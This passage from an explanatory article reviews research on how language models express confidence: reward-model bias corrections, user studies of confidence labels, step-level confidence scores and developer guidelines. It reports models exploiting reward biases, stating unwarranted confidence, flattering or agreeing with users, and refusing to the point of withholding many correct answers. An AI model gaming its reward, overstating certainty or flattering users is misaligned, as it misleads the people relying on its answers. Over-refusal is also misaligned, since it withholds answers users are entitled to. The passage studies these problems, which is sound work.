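These methods reward a number, but most users see only words, so developers would still have to either teach the model to turn the number into suitable wording or display the number beside the answer.

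The reward also depends on reliable fact-checking of each answer. In the earlier example, raters who missed errors approved 88% of the confident answers from a model that was right 60% of the time. If those raters judged the answers, the Brier score would reward the model for stating 88% confidence.

### When one correction creates another bias

Where no one can check the answers, developers still rely on reward models. They could correct a reward model's penalty on hedges directly, for example by removing its hedging direction. But a model that can no longer gain reward from one feature may be rewarded for another. *Reward Bias Substitution* defines this as a failure in which correcting one bias redirects training towards a related one.

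In the study's main example, a length penalty made a model more confident. At the highest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a right answer got a higher confidence score than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the penalty had worked.

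Hedges add words, so a penalty on length also discourages hedging. If hedged answers are longer, a reward model that stops penalising doubt may also favour long answers more strongly. A model could also learn to flatter or agree with users while expressing the right amount of doubt about facts. These last two effects are predictions, since the experiment changed only the treatment of length.

The correction might also go too far. Suppose it replaces the bonus for confident wording with a 0.1-point bonus for hedging, and $\beta=0.1$. Among equally good answers, ideal training would then reduce the share of confident ones from 50% to 27%. The model would hedge more often, but readers could not tell from its hedges which answers were wrong.

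Developers can't rule out these problems by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers. The researchers prove that such a test can give identical results whether a correction removed a bias, redirected it or went too far, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. This is because the trained model writes new answers, on which the remaining biases may have a different effect. The proof pairs one corrected reward model with four starting models, and the outcome depends on which starting model the developer trains.

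The researchers also retested Fein and colleagues' method by using it to remove a bias towards length. When each corrected reward model chose the best of several answers, the correction helped with four of the five models but did harm with the other. The researchers then reviewed 30 published studies of such corrections and found that none reported enough to show that its correction removed a bias without creating another problem.

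They recommend testing a correction with at least two different starting models, either by training them or by selecting the best of several answers. Developers should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with accuracy. This takes more work than scoring a fixed set of answers, and it can detect only the side effects that someone measures.

### Do users want decisive answers?

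Users may dislike the result even if ratings or rewards are corrected perfectly. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers, which is partly why preference tuning produces them. Constant hedging slows people down and can look like incompetence, especially in coding and writing. It also doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

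The three researchers, from Google Research and Tel Aviv University, agree that uniform hedging is useless, but say a model can express doubt about one date or one line of code and state the rest plainly. For example, a reply about a historical figure might give the birthplace and profession without qualification and add "I'm not certain of the year" after the date of birth. The researchers exclude creative tasks, where users may want invention.

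They see hedging as an alternative to refusing. In a simulation, a model gets 25% of its answers wrong. Its confidence is well calibrated, but it is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 71% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by refusing the least certain questions, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even if it ranked answers correctly 85% of the time, near the top of the range they found in earlier studies, it would have to withhold about 28%. Hedging lets the user see those answers with a warning.

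Yona and colleagues want a model's wording to match its internal confidence, which is a more modest goal than matching accuracy. A model that meets this goal will still state a wrong answer plainly when its internal confidence is high. They accept these cases as "honest mistakes" that only better knowledge can fix.

Some evidence suggests that users want to know how sure a chatbot is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 in the United States, all of whom thought this information would be useful. One said it would help decide "how much research I should put in myself". Most would tolerate low confidence in a right answer, but high confidence in a wrong one seriously damaged their trust.

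The preferences people state in interviews may differ from those they show when rating answers. The participants also disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and one assumed that a confident chatbot had already checked its facts. In the same researchers' survey of 1,000 AI users, people mainly verified answers by looking elsewhere or checking sources, rather than by relying on the chatbot's confidence.

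The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw right or wrong answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or information about sources. These indicators had a small effect on what people thought of the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator. The results give little sign that users will strongly reject a chatbot for showing doubt, but they suggest that a simple label won't do much to protect users.

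### Can doubt be attached to the right detail?

Expressing doubt about a specific detail works only if the model can identify which detail is doubtful. Wu and colleagues trained models to give each step of a mathematical solution its own confidence score, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful steps. They had no labels for individual steps, so they combined the scores into one number and based the reward on that number and whether the final answer was right.

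Multiplying the scores worked less well than taking the lowest one. If ten steps each score 80%, their product is 11%, which may be a fair estimate for the whole solution, but 80% is too high for a wrong step. Taking the minimum encourages the model to give a low score to the step most likely to be wrong. With this method, the chance that a correct step scored higher than an incorrect one rose from 0.62 to 0.79 on very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 judged which steps were correct, so any mistakes it made affect these figures. The result shows that models can learn to place doubt more accurately, but it does not show that users benefit.

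Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond when an AI expresses doubt in the right places. Their 210 participants viewed recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place, then judged whether the AI had chosen correctly. In the basic version, participants couldn't see the board and accepted 78% of the wrong moves. When the AI described the chosen piece precisely and hedged on the wrong moves, they accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

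This is strong evidence that selective hedging can help, but the researchers placed the hedges using their knowledge of which moves were wrong. When they instead used the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance, participants responded to the hedges but didn't make better decisions. The researchers conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Each hedge applied to a single move, so the study doesn't test a warning about one detail in a long answer.

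Studies of highlighted text come closer to that case, and their results are mixed. Warren and colleagues describe one in which highlighting text by its factual accuracy made answers easier to check and increased trust. In another, highlighting uncertain passages reduced reliance on wrong answers but also led people to reject more correct ones. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, the shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking doubt only where it applies can avoid the nuisance of constant hedging, but its benefit depends on whether the marks are accurately placed and users understand them.

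### What developers' guidelines say

Developers' published guidelines ask for this kind of selective doubt. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a May 2024 document on how its models should behave, ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The 2025 version advised models to express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

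When a model should hedge depends on how far apart the outcomes are scored, as well as how they are ranked. In the earlier example with scores out of 10, a confident wrong answer scored 2, and hedging gave a higher average score when the chance of being right was below 50%. If a confident wrong answer scored -1 instead, the ranking would stay the same, but hedging would give a higher average score at any chance below about 71%. To use such a guideline in training, developers have to decide how much worse a confident mistake is than a hedged one, and raters or automatic checkers have to recognise the mistake.
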